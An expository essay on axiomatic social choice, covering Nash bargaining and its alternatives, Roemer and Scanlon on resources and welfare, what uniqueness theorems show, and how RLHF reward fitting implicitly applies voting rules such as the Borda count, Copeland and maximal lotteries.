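Ana and Ben value slices of the cake differently, so symmetry doesn't apply to them if it requires that swapping them leave both the alternatives and the preferences the same. Nash's proof connects such a case to a symmetric one by representing it in terms of utility pairs. If the axioms refer to the actual alternatives, they no longer relate two problems just because the problems have the same utility pairs.

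de Clippel restores the uniqueness result with a further axiom. He considers two selfish people who can agree on lotteries over bundles of goods and get nothing if they disagree. Under the new axiom, if the available outcomes stay the same and people's preferences change only over unavailable ones, the solution must not change. He combines this with efficiency, anonymity, contraction independence and the requirement that both people gain. He also assumes that both people are indifferent among all the lotteries in the solution, and that any other available lottery they consider just as good belongs to it too. Only Nash's solution satisfies all of these. Scale invariance is no longer a separate axiom, because the problem contains preferences and not utility numbers.

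Without the new axiom, other solutions are possible. One converts each person's lottery into the sure amount of money they consider just as good, then makes the smaller amount as large as possible. In the earlier example with $100, where Ana's utility is the amount she gets and Ben's is the square root of the amount he gets, this solution gives each of them $50, while Nash's gives Ana $67 and Ben $33.

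If the whole $100 must go to one of them, the same solution gives Ana a 38 percent chance and Ben a 62 percent chance, because each chance is worth about $38 for certain to the person who has it. But neither can get $38 for certain, so the solution depends on their preferences about an unavailable outcome, which the new axiom forbids. Each wants the highest possible chance of winning, so their relevant preferences are the same, and by anonymity each gets a 50 percent chance, as under Nash's solution.

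These axioms also rule out the equal split of the cake. The equal split gives Ana and Ben the same utilities as a lottery in which Ana has a two-thirds chance of the whole cake and Ben has a one-third chance. If the equal split is a solution, this lottery must be one too. Suppose we now remove every division except those that give the whole cake to one person or leave both with nothing. Contraction independence implies that the lottery would still be a solution. But each person must have a 50 percent chance in this smaller problem, as with the $100.

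Someone who favours the equal split can reply that a slice of cake and a gamble on the whole cake needn't be equally fair, even if both people are indifferent between them. De Clippel recognizes that one might want to avoid lotteries where possible, but thinks treating such outcomes as interchangeable is more reasonable in bargaining than in social choice. His defence of the new axiom also fits bargaining best. If people negotiate by a procedure that can lead only to available outcomes, their preferences about unavailable ones won't affect the result.

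The axioms require equal chances even when one person's prize is much larger than the other's, and equal chances are harder to accept as fair in that case. Roth and Malouf's players, for example, moved away from equal chances when they knew both prizes.

de Clippel (2015), in *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory*, extends his characterization of Nash's solution to some preferences that violate expected-utility theory. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a similar characterization only if people can bargain over more than one good.

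Other axioms about concrete goods select a different solution from Nash's. Chen and Maskin study two people who divide a stock of goods and use their shares for production. Their axioms require that the outcome is efficient, that people with identical utility functions get equal utility, and that neither person loses when technology improves. The only solution that satisfies these axioms gives both people equal utility in every case.

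### Which goods are at stake

In 1986, Roemer proposed axioms meant to express the view of egalitarians who want to equalize people's resources instead of their welfare. He then proved that any rule satisfying the axioms must equalize welfare. One axiom requires that if we first hand out the goods that only one person likes, the remaining goods go to the same people as when we distribute everything at once.

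In his motivating story, Andrea and Bob get different amounts of utility from corn because their endorphin levels differ. Endorphins are a kind of hidden resource, so a resource egalitarian seems to have a reason to compensate Bob, who is worse off.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon agrees with Roemer that justice depends on which goods people receive, but denies that the axioms describe equality of resources. *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (Scanlon 1986) points out that Roemer's consistency axiom applies whenever two distributions have the same effects on utility, even if they involve different goods and no hidden resources. The natural reason to accept such a broad axiom is that utility already includes everything relevant to justice, but an egalitarian about resources would deny that it does. Chen and Maskin support this criticism with the formal point that the axiom implies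 welfarism in the cases Roemer considers.

Scanlon's alternative starts from interests that people share even when their preferences differ, such as food, shelter, education and the opportunity to practise a religion. A fair distribution would give people the means to pursue these interests, but wouldn't try to equalize the utility they get from them. He considers someone whose religion imposes heavy burdens or causes a great deal of guilt. Equalizing welfare would seem to require compensating that person, as if their conviction were bad luck. Scanlon finds this odd, since believers accept such burdens because they think their religion is right.

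Any list of shared interests is open to dispute, and Roemer worried that it would impose values on people who don't hold them. Scanlon accepts that the list needs a defence, but he argues that "preference" is only one kind of consideration, and not a very strong one. Someone who objects to the list has to name an interest that it neglects. Cal can appeal to an interest in health that Ana and Ben share if his 18 units come from medical treatment, but if they come from a boat, he needs a better argument than how much he wants it.

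## Whether uniqueness marks a natural concept

Every aggregation rule is the only one that satisfies some list of axioms. For example, when two people vote on options a and b, only one rule satisfies neutrality, positive responsiveness, and the condition that a wins whenever the first voter supports a and the second supports b. That rule makes the first voter a dictator. The added condition gives the first voter the power to settle disagreements, so the rule's uniqueness is not evidence that it is fair.

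A uniqueness theorem isn't enough to make a rule natural. A natural rule should matter for reasons beyond one list of axioms, so that people with different purposes keep arriving at it.

### What people can learn from an equivalence

In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) ask what economists gain from proving that two descriptions are equivalent. They mostly discuss theories of individual choice, but they think axioms are similarly useful as arguments in social choice.

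Gilboa and colleagues give the example of advice to maximize a utility function. Many people find this advice strange, especially when emotions are involved. They are more willing to accept that they should be able to compare any two options and that their preferences should be transitive. With a finite list of options, a theorem shows that these two conditions are equivalent to maximizing a utility function, so people who accept the conditions have accepted the advice without noticing. Gilboa and colleagues call such theorems rhetoric, meaning an argument that honestly convinces someone and that she might use herself in the next debate. They add that the theorems would be useless to anyone who could immediately recognize every tautology.

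An argument of this kind changed economics around 1950. Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz at first saw expected-utility theory as one special case among many. Leonard Savage persuaded them to treat it as the benchmark, largely through letters and conversations about von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that the independence axiom follows from his sure-thing principle, which says roughly that if you would make the same choice whether or not an event happens, you should make that choice before you know whether it will happen. Economists had not yet developed the theory's applications, so nobody could judge it by its successes. Harsanyi's theorem relies on the same axioms, so part of its appeal comes from that debate.

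People can discover an unexpected consequence of the axioms only if they can judge each axiom separately. In an interview (Chun and Chambers 2021, *William Thomson*), Thomson asks whether the man on the street would understand the idea behind an axiom and endorse it, at least in some circumstances. He also accepts less compelling axioms as temporary "crutches" when a problem is otherwise too hard. He thinks that working out what value judgments imply is value-free, and that economists can leave the judgments to policymakers, judges and citizens.

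The case for a rule is stronger if axioms justified on different grounds lead to it, because it then depends less on any one of them. It is also stronger if the result still holds under a weaker version of an axiom. Endriss and Schmidtlein report that Thomson recommends this check for impossibility theorems, and it works for uniqueness theorems too. For example, Holliday and Pacuit's proof of May's theorem needs only a weak form of positive responsiveness.

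### Reading the theorem backwards

Plott (1976) argued in *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* that when axioms turn out to be inconsistent, we have to change our philosophical positions. A uniqueness theorem can force a similar change. Someone who accepts May's axioms but rejects majority rule between two options has to give up either an axiom or the objection to majority rule, and the proof doesn't determine which.

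Gilboa and colleagues point out that if 78 percent of the people in a survey choose as utility maximizers would, then exactly 78 percent satisfy the equivalent axioms, so restating the theory as axioms doesn't improve its fit to the data. Likewise, anyone who thinks majority rule wrongs the neighbours who would lose their gardens must also think that at least one of May's axioms is wrong in that case. The rule is exactly as acceptable as all its axioms together, and together they can be less acceptable than any one of them seems separately. If someone is 90 percent confident in each of three axioms, and the doubts are unrelated, their confidence in all three is 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

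*Justice for the symbolically inclined* (1996), the political philosopher Brian Barry's Times Higher Education review of a book by Roemer, describes a disagreement of this kind. Two people must agree on the odds of a lottery in which either one wins a silver dollar or the other wins a Rolls-Royce, and if they don't agree, neither gets anything. Nash's solution is a fair coin toss. Roemer thinks it obvious that the person who can win only a dollar should get much better odds, which would mean giving up one of Nash's axioms. Barry suggests the reasoning is that this person has little to lose if the talks fail, but replies that this person also has little to gain by holding out. He thinks the case is too peculiar for our everyday sense of bargaining to be reliable. Both accept the mathematics but differ over whether to trust the axioms or the intuition.

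Theorists may also choose axioms to fit a rule they already like. Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (2001) warns against starting from the wish for a neat characterization instead of from the properties that matter. But a reader of the finished theorem often can't tell whether the axioms or the rule came first.

In a deliberately silly example, Gilboa and colleagues imagine someone proposing the independence axiom only for lotteries whose prizes are all prime numbers of dollars. Most people would trust this version less than the original, even though it is logically weaker and so should be easier to accept. They would wonder why the other lotteries were left out, and suspect that the axiom had failed there. A version that leaves out lotteries with probabilities below 10 percent would be more convincing, because experiments have shown that people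 have trouble with small probabilities. The usual virtues of an axiom can therefore conflict. *Axioms in mathematical practice* (Schlimm, 2013) finds the same in mathematics, where axioms are supposed to be few, simple and self-evident.

Several theorems that single out the same rule only partly reduce the suspicion. Theorists like to find new axioms for famous rules, so a long list of characterizations may only show that a rule is famous. The agreement is better evidence that the rule is natural if the axioms come from a separate concern and could easily have led to a different rule.

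### Counting the rules that each axiom excludes

Endriss and Schmidtlein try to measure how much an axiom assumes. They define its strength as the share of all possible rules that it excludes. With two voters, two options (a and b) and no abstentions, there are four profiles. A rule can return a, b or a tie for each profile, so there are 3⁴, or 81, possible rules.

Anonymity requires the same result for both ways the voters can disagree. That leaves three results to choose freely, so 27 rules are anonymous. Neutrality means that the result when both vote for a determines the result when both vote for b, and the result for one way of disagreeing determines the result for the other. That leaves two results to choose freely, so 9 rules are neutral.

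Positive responsiveness allows 13 rules. If a rule follows the voters whenever they agree, the axiom doesn't restrict what happens when they disagree. Each of the two possible disagreements can then have any of three results, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules. In the remaining rules, an option wins or ties with no votes. Any vote for it must then make it the sole winner, which determines every other result. There are four such rules, because the option can be a or b, and can win or tie.

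| Axioms imposed | Rules left |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Anonymity | 27 |
| Neutrality | 9 |
| Positive responsiveness | 13 |
| Anonymity and neutrality | 3 |
| Anonymity and positive responsiveness | 7 |
| Neutrality and positive responsiveness | 3 |
| All three | 1 |

The three axioms exclude 54, 72 and 68 rules separately, and 80 together. Endriss and Schmidtlein measure how surprising a theorem is by dividing the strength of the combined axioms by the sum of their separate strengths. For May's theorem this gives

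80 / (54 + 72 + 68) ≈ 0.41.

The score would be 1 if no rule violated more than one axiom. A low score means that the axioms overlap a lot, so they assume more than the result needs. If we replace positive responsiveness with a ban on ties, no rule satisfies all three axioms. This impossibility scores 81/191, or about 0.42, which makes it slightly more surprising than May's theorem.

Endriss and Schmidtlein also measure how much each axiom contributes to a result by adding the axioms one at a time, counting how many further rules each one excludes, and averaging over every possible order. For May's theorem, the same calculation attributes about 31.7 of the 80 excluded rules to neutrality, 27.7 to positive responsiveness and 20.7 to anonymity. Anonymity excludes 54 rules if it comes first but only two if it comes last. Those two are the dictatorships of the first and the second voter, so anonymity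 is the only one of the three axioms that excludes them, even though its average contribution is the smallest.

This shows a limit of the measures. They count every possible rule equally, however absurd, so they don't reflect the reasons for excluding it. They also don't show when an axiom is arbitrary. Suppose we replace positive responsiveness with unanimity, which requires an option to win if both people vote for it. Nine rules satisfy unanimity, and together with anonymity and neutrality it still singles out majority rule, with a surprise score of 80/198, or 0.40. If we require unanimity only for option a, 27 rules satisfy the axiom, but neutrality extends the requirement to b, so majority rule is still the only survivor. The score rises to 80/180, or 0.44, even though limiting the axiom to a is arbitrary. Endriss and Schmidtlein prove that weakening an axiom in a theorem always raises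 the score if the result stays the same.

The strength of an axiom also depends on the numbers of voters and options. With three voters and two options, neutrality excludes all but 81 of the 6,561 rules, so its strength is about 0.988. The requirement to elect any Condorcet winner is stronger than neutrality with three options and an odd number of voters, but weaker with four options.

It isn't surprising that about one rule remains. If the three axioms were unrelated, we would expect them to leave 81 × 27/81 × 9/81 × 13/81 rules, or about half a rule. May's theorem is striking because the remaining rule is sensible and people were already using it, which a count of possible rules can't measure. Endriss and Schmidtlein accept that any useful analysis has to start and end with the ethical content of the axioms. Mongin (2003), in *L'axiomatisation et les théories économiques*, similarly warned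 against reading too much into technical results.

### Entropy and the Shapley value

Claude Shannon proved a uniqueness theorem for entropy, his measure of uncertainty, and later work strongly supported the measure. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* requires the measure to change continuously with the probabilities and to grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. If a choice happens in two stages, the total uncertainty must equal that of the first stage plus that of the second, weighted by the probability of reaching it. Only −Σ p log p satisfies these conditions, apart from the choice of unit. For four messages with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, it gives 1.75 bits. Shannon didn't think his theory needed the theorem, and he expected the consequences of the definition to justify the definition. The main consequence is about codes, which play no part in his conditions. If we write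 the four messages as 0, 10, 110 and 111, they use 1.75 binary digits on average, and no binary code that can be decoded reliably uses fewer.

Entropy also has rivals, because other conditions lead to other formulas. *An overview of generalized entropic forms* (2021) sorts most of those it examines into three families, each with two adjustable parameters. Some have proved useful too. Alfréd Rényi's entropies, for instance, have their own role in coding, according to *Generalized statistics*. Having axioms doesn't distinguish the generalized measures, so Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, asks which of them may be useful.

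The Shapley value shows that a uniqueness theorem can leave open the important question of how to apply the method it singles out. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings by giving each member the average of what they add over every order in which the team could form. Endriss and Schmidtlein divide credit among axioms in the same way. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that satisfies a few axioms. Critics found one of them, additivity, less convincing than the rest, but later theorists derived the same value without it. Developers also use the Shapley value to explain an AI model's output, treating the input features as the team. Suppose a model scores rich loan applicants 100 and poor ones 0, and ignores their postcodes. Half the applicants are rich and all live in one postcode, while the poor applicants all live in another. A rich applicant scores 50 points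 above average. To divide those 50 points between income and postcode, we have to decide what score to expect if we know only the postcode. If we draw the missing income at random from all applicants, we expect 50, and income gets all the credit. If we infer the income from the postcode, we expect 100, and each feature gets 25 points. Both explanations satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, but only the second gives credit to the postcode, which the model ignores.

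### Applying the tests to May, Harsanyi and Nash

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a rule that has a uniqueness theorem:

- Can people defend each axiom without mentioning the rule?
- Does the rule come back when the axioms are different or weaker?
- Does the theorem determine an answer, or does the user have to supply a further input that decides it?
- Is the rule useful for something its axioms don't mention?

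Majority rule between two options has a good claim to be a natural concept. Anonymity and neutrality have obvious defences that don't depend on majority rule, though the defence of positive responsiveness is weaker for groups that can leave a matter undecided. Duggan reaches the same rule out of concern for consistent rankings, and Dasgupta and Maskin reach it out of concern about voters misreporting their preferences. The user has to supply only the two options and the votes.

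Majority rule is also useful for finding the truth, which is not part of May's axioms. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 101 people, the chance is about 98 percent. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it gives people a reason to use majority rule even if they don't care about treating voters equally. But the theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't cover conflicts like the one about the road.

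Majority rule succeeds only with two options, because its extensions to three or more conflict. Naturalness also doesn't guarantee justice. As Barry reports, Roemer points out that the option a majority prefers to every other may be one in which an ethnic minority is killed.

One part of Harsanyi's result, the claim that group utility is some weighted sum of individual utilities, passes most of the tests. Pareto indifference can be defended independently of the theorem, although Diamond's coin-toss example makes it harder to defend expected-utility theory for the group in the same way. Milnor's argument also leads to a sum, without using lotteries, and a group that violates the Pareto principle only slightly still has a utility close to a weighted sum.

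A sum is also useful when a group faces a series of decisions and people's gains add up. Suppose Ana and Ben first choose between (10, 1) and (4, 4), and then between (1, 10) and (4, 4). If they maximize the product each time, they choose (4, 4) twice and end up with 8 each. If they maximize the sum, they get 11 each. This is only modest confirmation that the sum is a natural concept, because the series of decisions plays much the same role as the lotteries in Harsanyi's proof.

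The other part is choosing a particular sum. Here Harsanyi's theorem resembles the Shapley value, because the user has to supply the weights. The weighted sum may be a natural form for a group's preferences, but the theorem gives no reason to regard any one set of weights as natural.

Nash's product has the most disputed axioms of the three rules, since both contraction independence and scale invariance have serious critics. But other sets of axioms also lead to it. Mariotti replaces contraction independence with a test of fairness and gets the same solution, and de Clippel derives it from axioms about concrete alternatives.

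The best support for Nash's solution comes from models of how people bargain. Barry notes that Roemer describes recent work answering the common complaint that the solution has no basis in individual behaviour. In the best-known model, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people, Ana and Ben, take turns making offers. Suppose each round of delay shrinks both people's gains to a fraction δ of what they were, and let a and b be what Ana and Ben get from their own offers. Ana offers Ben δb, just enough to stop him from waiting, so her offer gives (a, δb). Ben's offer gives (δa, b) for the same reason. In both offers, the product of the two gains is δab. As the delays get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the two offers move toward each other along the frontier. Two different points with equal products can merge only where the product is largest, so the agreement approaches Nash's solution.

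This model doesn't assume contraction independence, so its result is evidence that the product is more than a restatement of Nash's axioms. The result supports the product as a prediction about patient, self-interested bargainers, but it doesn't show that the outcome is fair. Roth and Malouf's players often behaved differently from that prediction when they knew each other's prizes.

The answer also depends on the starting point from which people measure their gains. According to Barry, Roemer concludes that a bargaining solution has moral significance only if we first change the bargaining situation to reflect ethical constraints, and that it would then be simpler to derive the answer directly from those constraints. His objection is strongest when an arbitrator picks the starting point because of the division it leads to. But an arbitrator who has a separate reason for the starting point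 still needs a way to share the gains.

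## The voting rules hidden in AI training on human comparisons

When there are more than two responses to choose from, standard RLHF ranks them by Borda score under idealized conditions. It doesn't apply majority rule, or add or multiply utilities. Developers can end up with other voting rules through choices that look purely technical, such as how they record a split vote.

### From comparisons to behaviour

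RLHF has three steps. In the first, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. In the second, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how people split:

share who prefer y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88 percent prefer the higher-scoring response. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. For the two answers about assisted dying, which split the annotators 60 to 40, the best gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41.

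In the third step, the developer trains the AI to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern and colleagues show that, ideally, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e raised to the power β × r(y), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the AI gave the two answers about assisted dying equally often before this step. With β = 1, it now gives them 60 and 40 percent of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 10, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the AI rarely gives the answer that forty people prefer.

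*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares a model trained only to predict text to lottery voting, because the model imitates many writers and gives more weight to those who wrote more. Raising β moves the AI from something like lottery voting toward always giving the highest-scoring response.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the developer knows how people split on every pair of responses, uses each pair equally often, and can give each response any score. Take a pair y and z where a share p of people prefer y, and let d = r(y) − r(z). The pair's loss is

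−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of a pair's loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, the predicted share minus the actual share. When the total loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to r(y) is zero, so the slopes for y's pairs must add up to zero. The predicted shares for y therefore add up to the same total as the actual shares, which is y's Borda score.

If we add a comparison of y with itself, which counts as ½ on both sides, the predicted total becomes the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. This sum is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

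The table applies this to the earlier election with 100 voters, treating a, b and c as three responses.

| Response | Share preferring it to a | to b | to c | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| b | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| c | 0.70 | 0.40 | – | 1.10 | 0.13 |

Response c gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 people prefer b to it. The fitted scores predict that only 48 percent prefer b. More data would not fix this, because the majority preferences form a cycle, which three scores cannot represent.

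### What changes when developers record only the majority's choice

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, and treat the rest of the information as noise. A split of 60 to 40 then counts as 100 to 0. As a result, the reward model ranks responses by how many others each one beats head-to-head, which is the Copeland rule. This rule puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and it gives a, b and c the same score because each beats one other response.

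An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows how much the labels can matter. Two of five people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If each person's comparisons count separately, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. If each pair instead gets a single label for the majority's choice, blue beats both other colours and red beats only green. A developer who uses majority labels only to clean the data would therefore also change the winner from red to blue.

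Labels are also all-or-nothing if only one person judges each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then respects majorities and picks Condorcet winners, but the majority for each pair is just the one person who judged it.

Red wins the Borda count because it is first or second on every ballot, while blue is last on two of them. The Borda count generally favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them. This can help an AI that talks to everyone, but critics complain that it rewards blandness. On the assisted-dying question, an answer that takes no position could win simply because few people rank it last.

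Maskin argued that Borda scores reflect strength of preference, but he assumed that the options arise independently of the voting rule. In RLHF, a language model usually writes the responses, so a response's Borda score measures how well it does against the other responses the model happened to produce. In the colour example, red wins only because green is also an option. If the five people compare only red and blue, blue wins by 3 to 2.

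### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Suppose a model adds c′, a paraphrase of c, to the three responses above. People treat c′ like c when they compare it with a or b, and they split evenly between c and c′. The totals are now 1.15 for a, 1.65 for b, and 1.60 each for c and c′. The lead has passed from c to b, although nobody's opinion of a, b or c has changed. Adding c′ gives b another 0.60, because people prefer b to c′ by 60 to 40, but gives c only 0.50.

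Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward fitting has this weakness even when the added response is only an approximate copy. Their version of the loss includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite and leaves the Borda order unchanged.

Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space and set its weight to the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. For example, if the space is a unit square, responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets about 0.395 and the one at (1, 1) drops to 0.025. Together these two near-copies have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two responses keep about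 0.34 and 0.24.

Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If a and b each have a weight of one-third, and c and c′ each have one-sixth, the order returns to c, b, a. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can't shift the scores much under this method if people have similar preferences about similar responses.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued mentions of food, art and romance. With the standard method, answers about romance had the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added to the dataset, answers about art did. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the copies. This shows that the problem can occur in text, but they built the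 dataset to produce it and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

The weights also depend on what the developer counts as similar. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in the space, even though people disagree sharply about them. Relative utilitarianism has a comparable problem, since someone has to decide which outcomes set each person's scale.

### When everyone prefers the response with the lower reward

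If a reward model can give every response its own score, it respects unanimous preferences, because the Borda count does. But developers need a reward model that can score responses nobody has compared. It has to calculate scores from features of the responses, so it can't set each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted in this way can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Their proof covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of the features, and applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar losses.

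They used six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. For example, four responses could each have a score for detail and a score for brevity. Two annotators care only about detail, so they rank the responses W, X, Y, Z. A third cares only about brevity and ranks them Y, Z, X, W.

| Response | Detail | Brevity | Fitted reward, with Z at 0 |
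|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 0 | 0.857 |
| X | 90 | 30 | 0.551 |
| Y | 1 | 41 | −0.003 |
| Z | 0 | 40 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer Y to Z, since Y scores one point higher on both detail and brevity. But the linear reward with the smallest Bradley–Terry loss gives about 0.0052 for each point of detail and −0.0085 for each point of brevity, so Y's reward is about 0.0033 lower than Z's.

The weight on brevity is negative, even though two annotators ignore brevity and the third prefers it. The two responses that the majority likes best happen to be the least brief, so a negative weight helps the reward fit the comparisons that favor them. Y and Z are so alike that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss on that pair, and it would worsen the fit for the other five pairs, which account for 15 of the 18 judgments.

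The failure here depends on disagreement between annotators, because disagreement stops the weights from growing. With a single annotator, the weights would grow without limit in a direction that eventually ranks every pair correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the developer limits the size of the weights, the failure can occur with just one annotator and three responses, because the fitting then prioritizes the pairs that differ most.

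Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair of responses must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. This rule respects unanimity, and when the majority's preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can represent, it returns that ranking. But it assumes that each annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward, and it replaces the standard loss with a different kind of calculation.

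Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can also violate unanimity. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. Three annotators are enough in both cases. The proof for polynomials uses enough responses to leave the polynomial no freedom: 4 for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So no model of fixed size in these classes respects unanimity on every dataset, but a model that is large compared with its dataset may respect it on that dataset.

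They also show that better-balanced data can prevent the failure. In the example, four of the six pairs contain a detailed response and a brief one, so the data barely separate the two features. If the differences between the compared responses instead point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, then under some further assumptions linear rewards respect unanimity, even for pairs outside the data. They can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real datasets won't meet these conditions exactly, but the result gives developers a reason to choose or reweight comparisons to come closer to them.

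How much this matters in practice depends on how often everyone agrees, and a hundred annotators rarely will. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the AI is judged on each. A reward model could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how far linear rewards are from satisfying unanimity and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and calculate the smallest total correction needed to satisfy both. A new response has no correction, so they also develop a method that penalizes the linear part of the reward for the comparisons it gets wrong.

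A test of the new method used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each vote, five people ranked four statements. With 500 votes at a time, a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of the other majority preferences. The new method reversed 0.4 percent and 1.7 percent, respectively.

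These figures show that the failure happens outside constructed examples. They are weaker evidence about which method is better, because the new one directly targets such reversals and the test used the same responses as the fitting. The reward models were also simpler than many in use, where developers often train the features as well as the weights.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Even a perfectly flexible reward model has to put cyclic preferences into a single order. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by working with the pairwise preferences directly. It sets up a game between two policies, where a policy assigns a probability to each possible response. Each policy draws a response to the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer. Training aims for the policy π with the best worst-case chance of winning:

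maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

If people who are indifferent choose at random, one response's chance of beating another is ½ plus half its margin as a share of the population. Maximizing the worst-case chance therefore also maximizes the worst-case margin, and the solution is a maximal lottery. For a, b and c, this is the lottery from the earlier election, with probabilities of 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. A policy that uses it wins half the time against any opponent. A policy that always gives c, the response with the highest reward, loses 60 percent of the time to one that always gives b.

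The "Nash" in the name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The players in this game are two AI policies, not the people whose preferences conflict, and the game has no disagreement point or product of gains.

In practice, a model can be trained by playing against itself. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that has the model write several responses to a prompt and rewards each one by the average share of people who prefer it to the others. This reward is again a kind of Borda score, but the alternatives change as the model learns. A response that scores well by beating weak alternatives loses that advantage once the model stops writing them. If a single reward function explains everyone's comparisons, the method has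 the same solution as maximizing that reward.

Exact copies don't distort a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can, however close they are. Nash learning therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of near-duplicates.

### The colour experiments

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers prompted the model to name its favourite colour. To build each dataset, they invented a population with known preferences and generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person. They then trained one copy of the model with a reward model and another by self-play.

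| Preferences in the population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Only red and blue, with three of five people preferring blue | blue | blue |
| The same five people, with green directly below red on every ballot | red | blue |
| Three colours in an evenly balanced cycle | green | each colour about a third of the time |

Where the table gives a single colour, the model chose it almost every time. The first two rows match the hand calculation, in which adding green moves the Borda winner from blue to red. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so standard RLHF gave green no advantage. Small random differences in training were enough to make the model choose green every time.

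The experiments confirm the theory only in a setting simple enough to work out on paper. The self-play model received the exact share of people who preferred each colour, while the RLHF model relied on learned scores. The researchers also removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, though that penalty would have made the results less extreme. For open-ended questions, a developer would have to estimate how people compare any two responses the model might write, and errors in those estimates would affect the self-play game too.

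The self-play model also has a drawback, because it always picks blue, which two of the five people rank last. Both approaches favour the answer about assisted dying that sixty people prefer. The other forty get their answer only to the extent that the developer keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

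## What it takes to apply sums or products of utility to an AI system

Harsanyi's and Nash's rules both start from utility numbers, but training data mostly record which of two responses someone preferred. Suppose half of a group's answers favour response Y and half favour Z. Everyone might be indifferent and pick at random, or half the people might strongly prefer Y and the other half strongly prefer Z. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, the data look the same in both cases.

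They also give an example where the choice between a sum and a product matters. Response Y gives everyone a utility of 2, while response Z gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, since both responses average 2. Y has the higher product, because for one person from each half it is 2 × 2 = 4 under Y and 3 × 1 = 3 under Z. If Z gave the luckier half 3.2 instead of 3, Z would have the higher sum and Y would still have the higher product. In both versions, people who always pick the response they prefer would split evenly between Y and Z.

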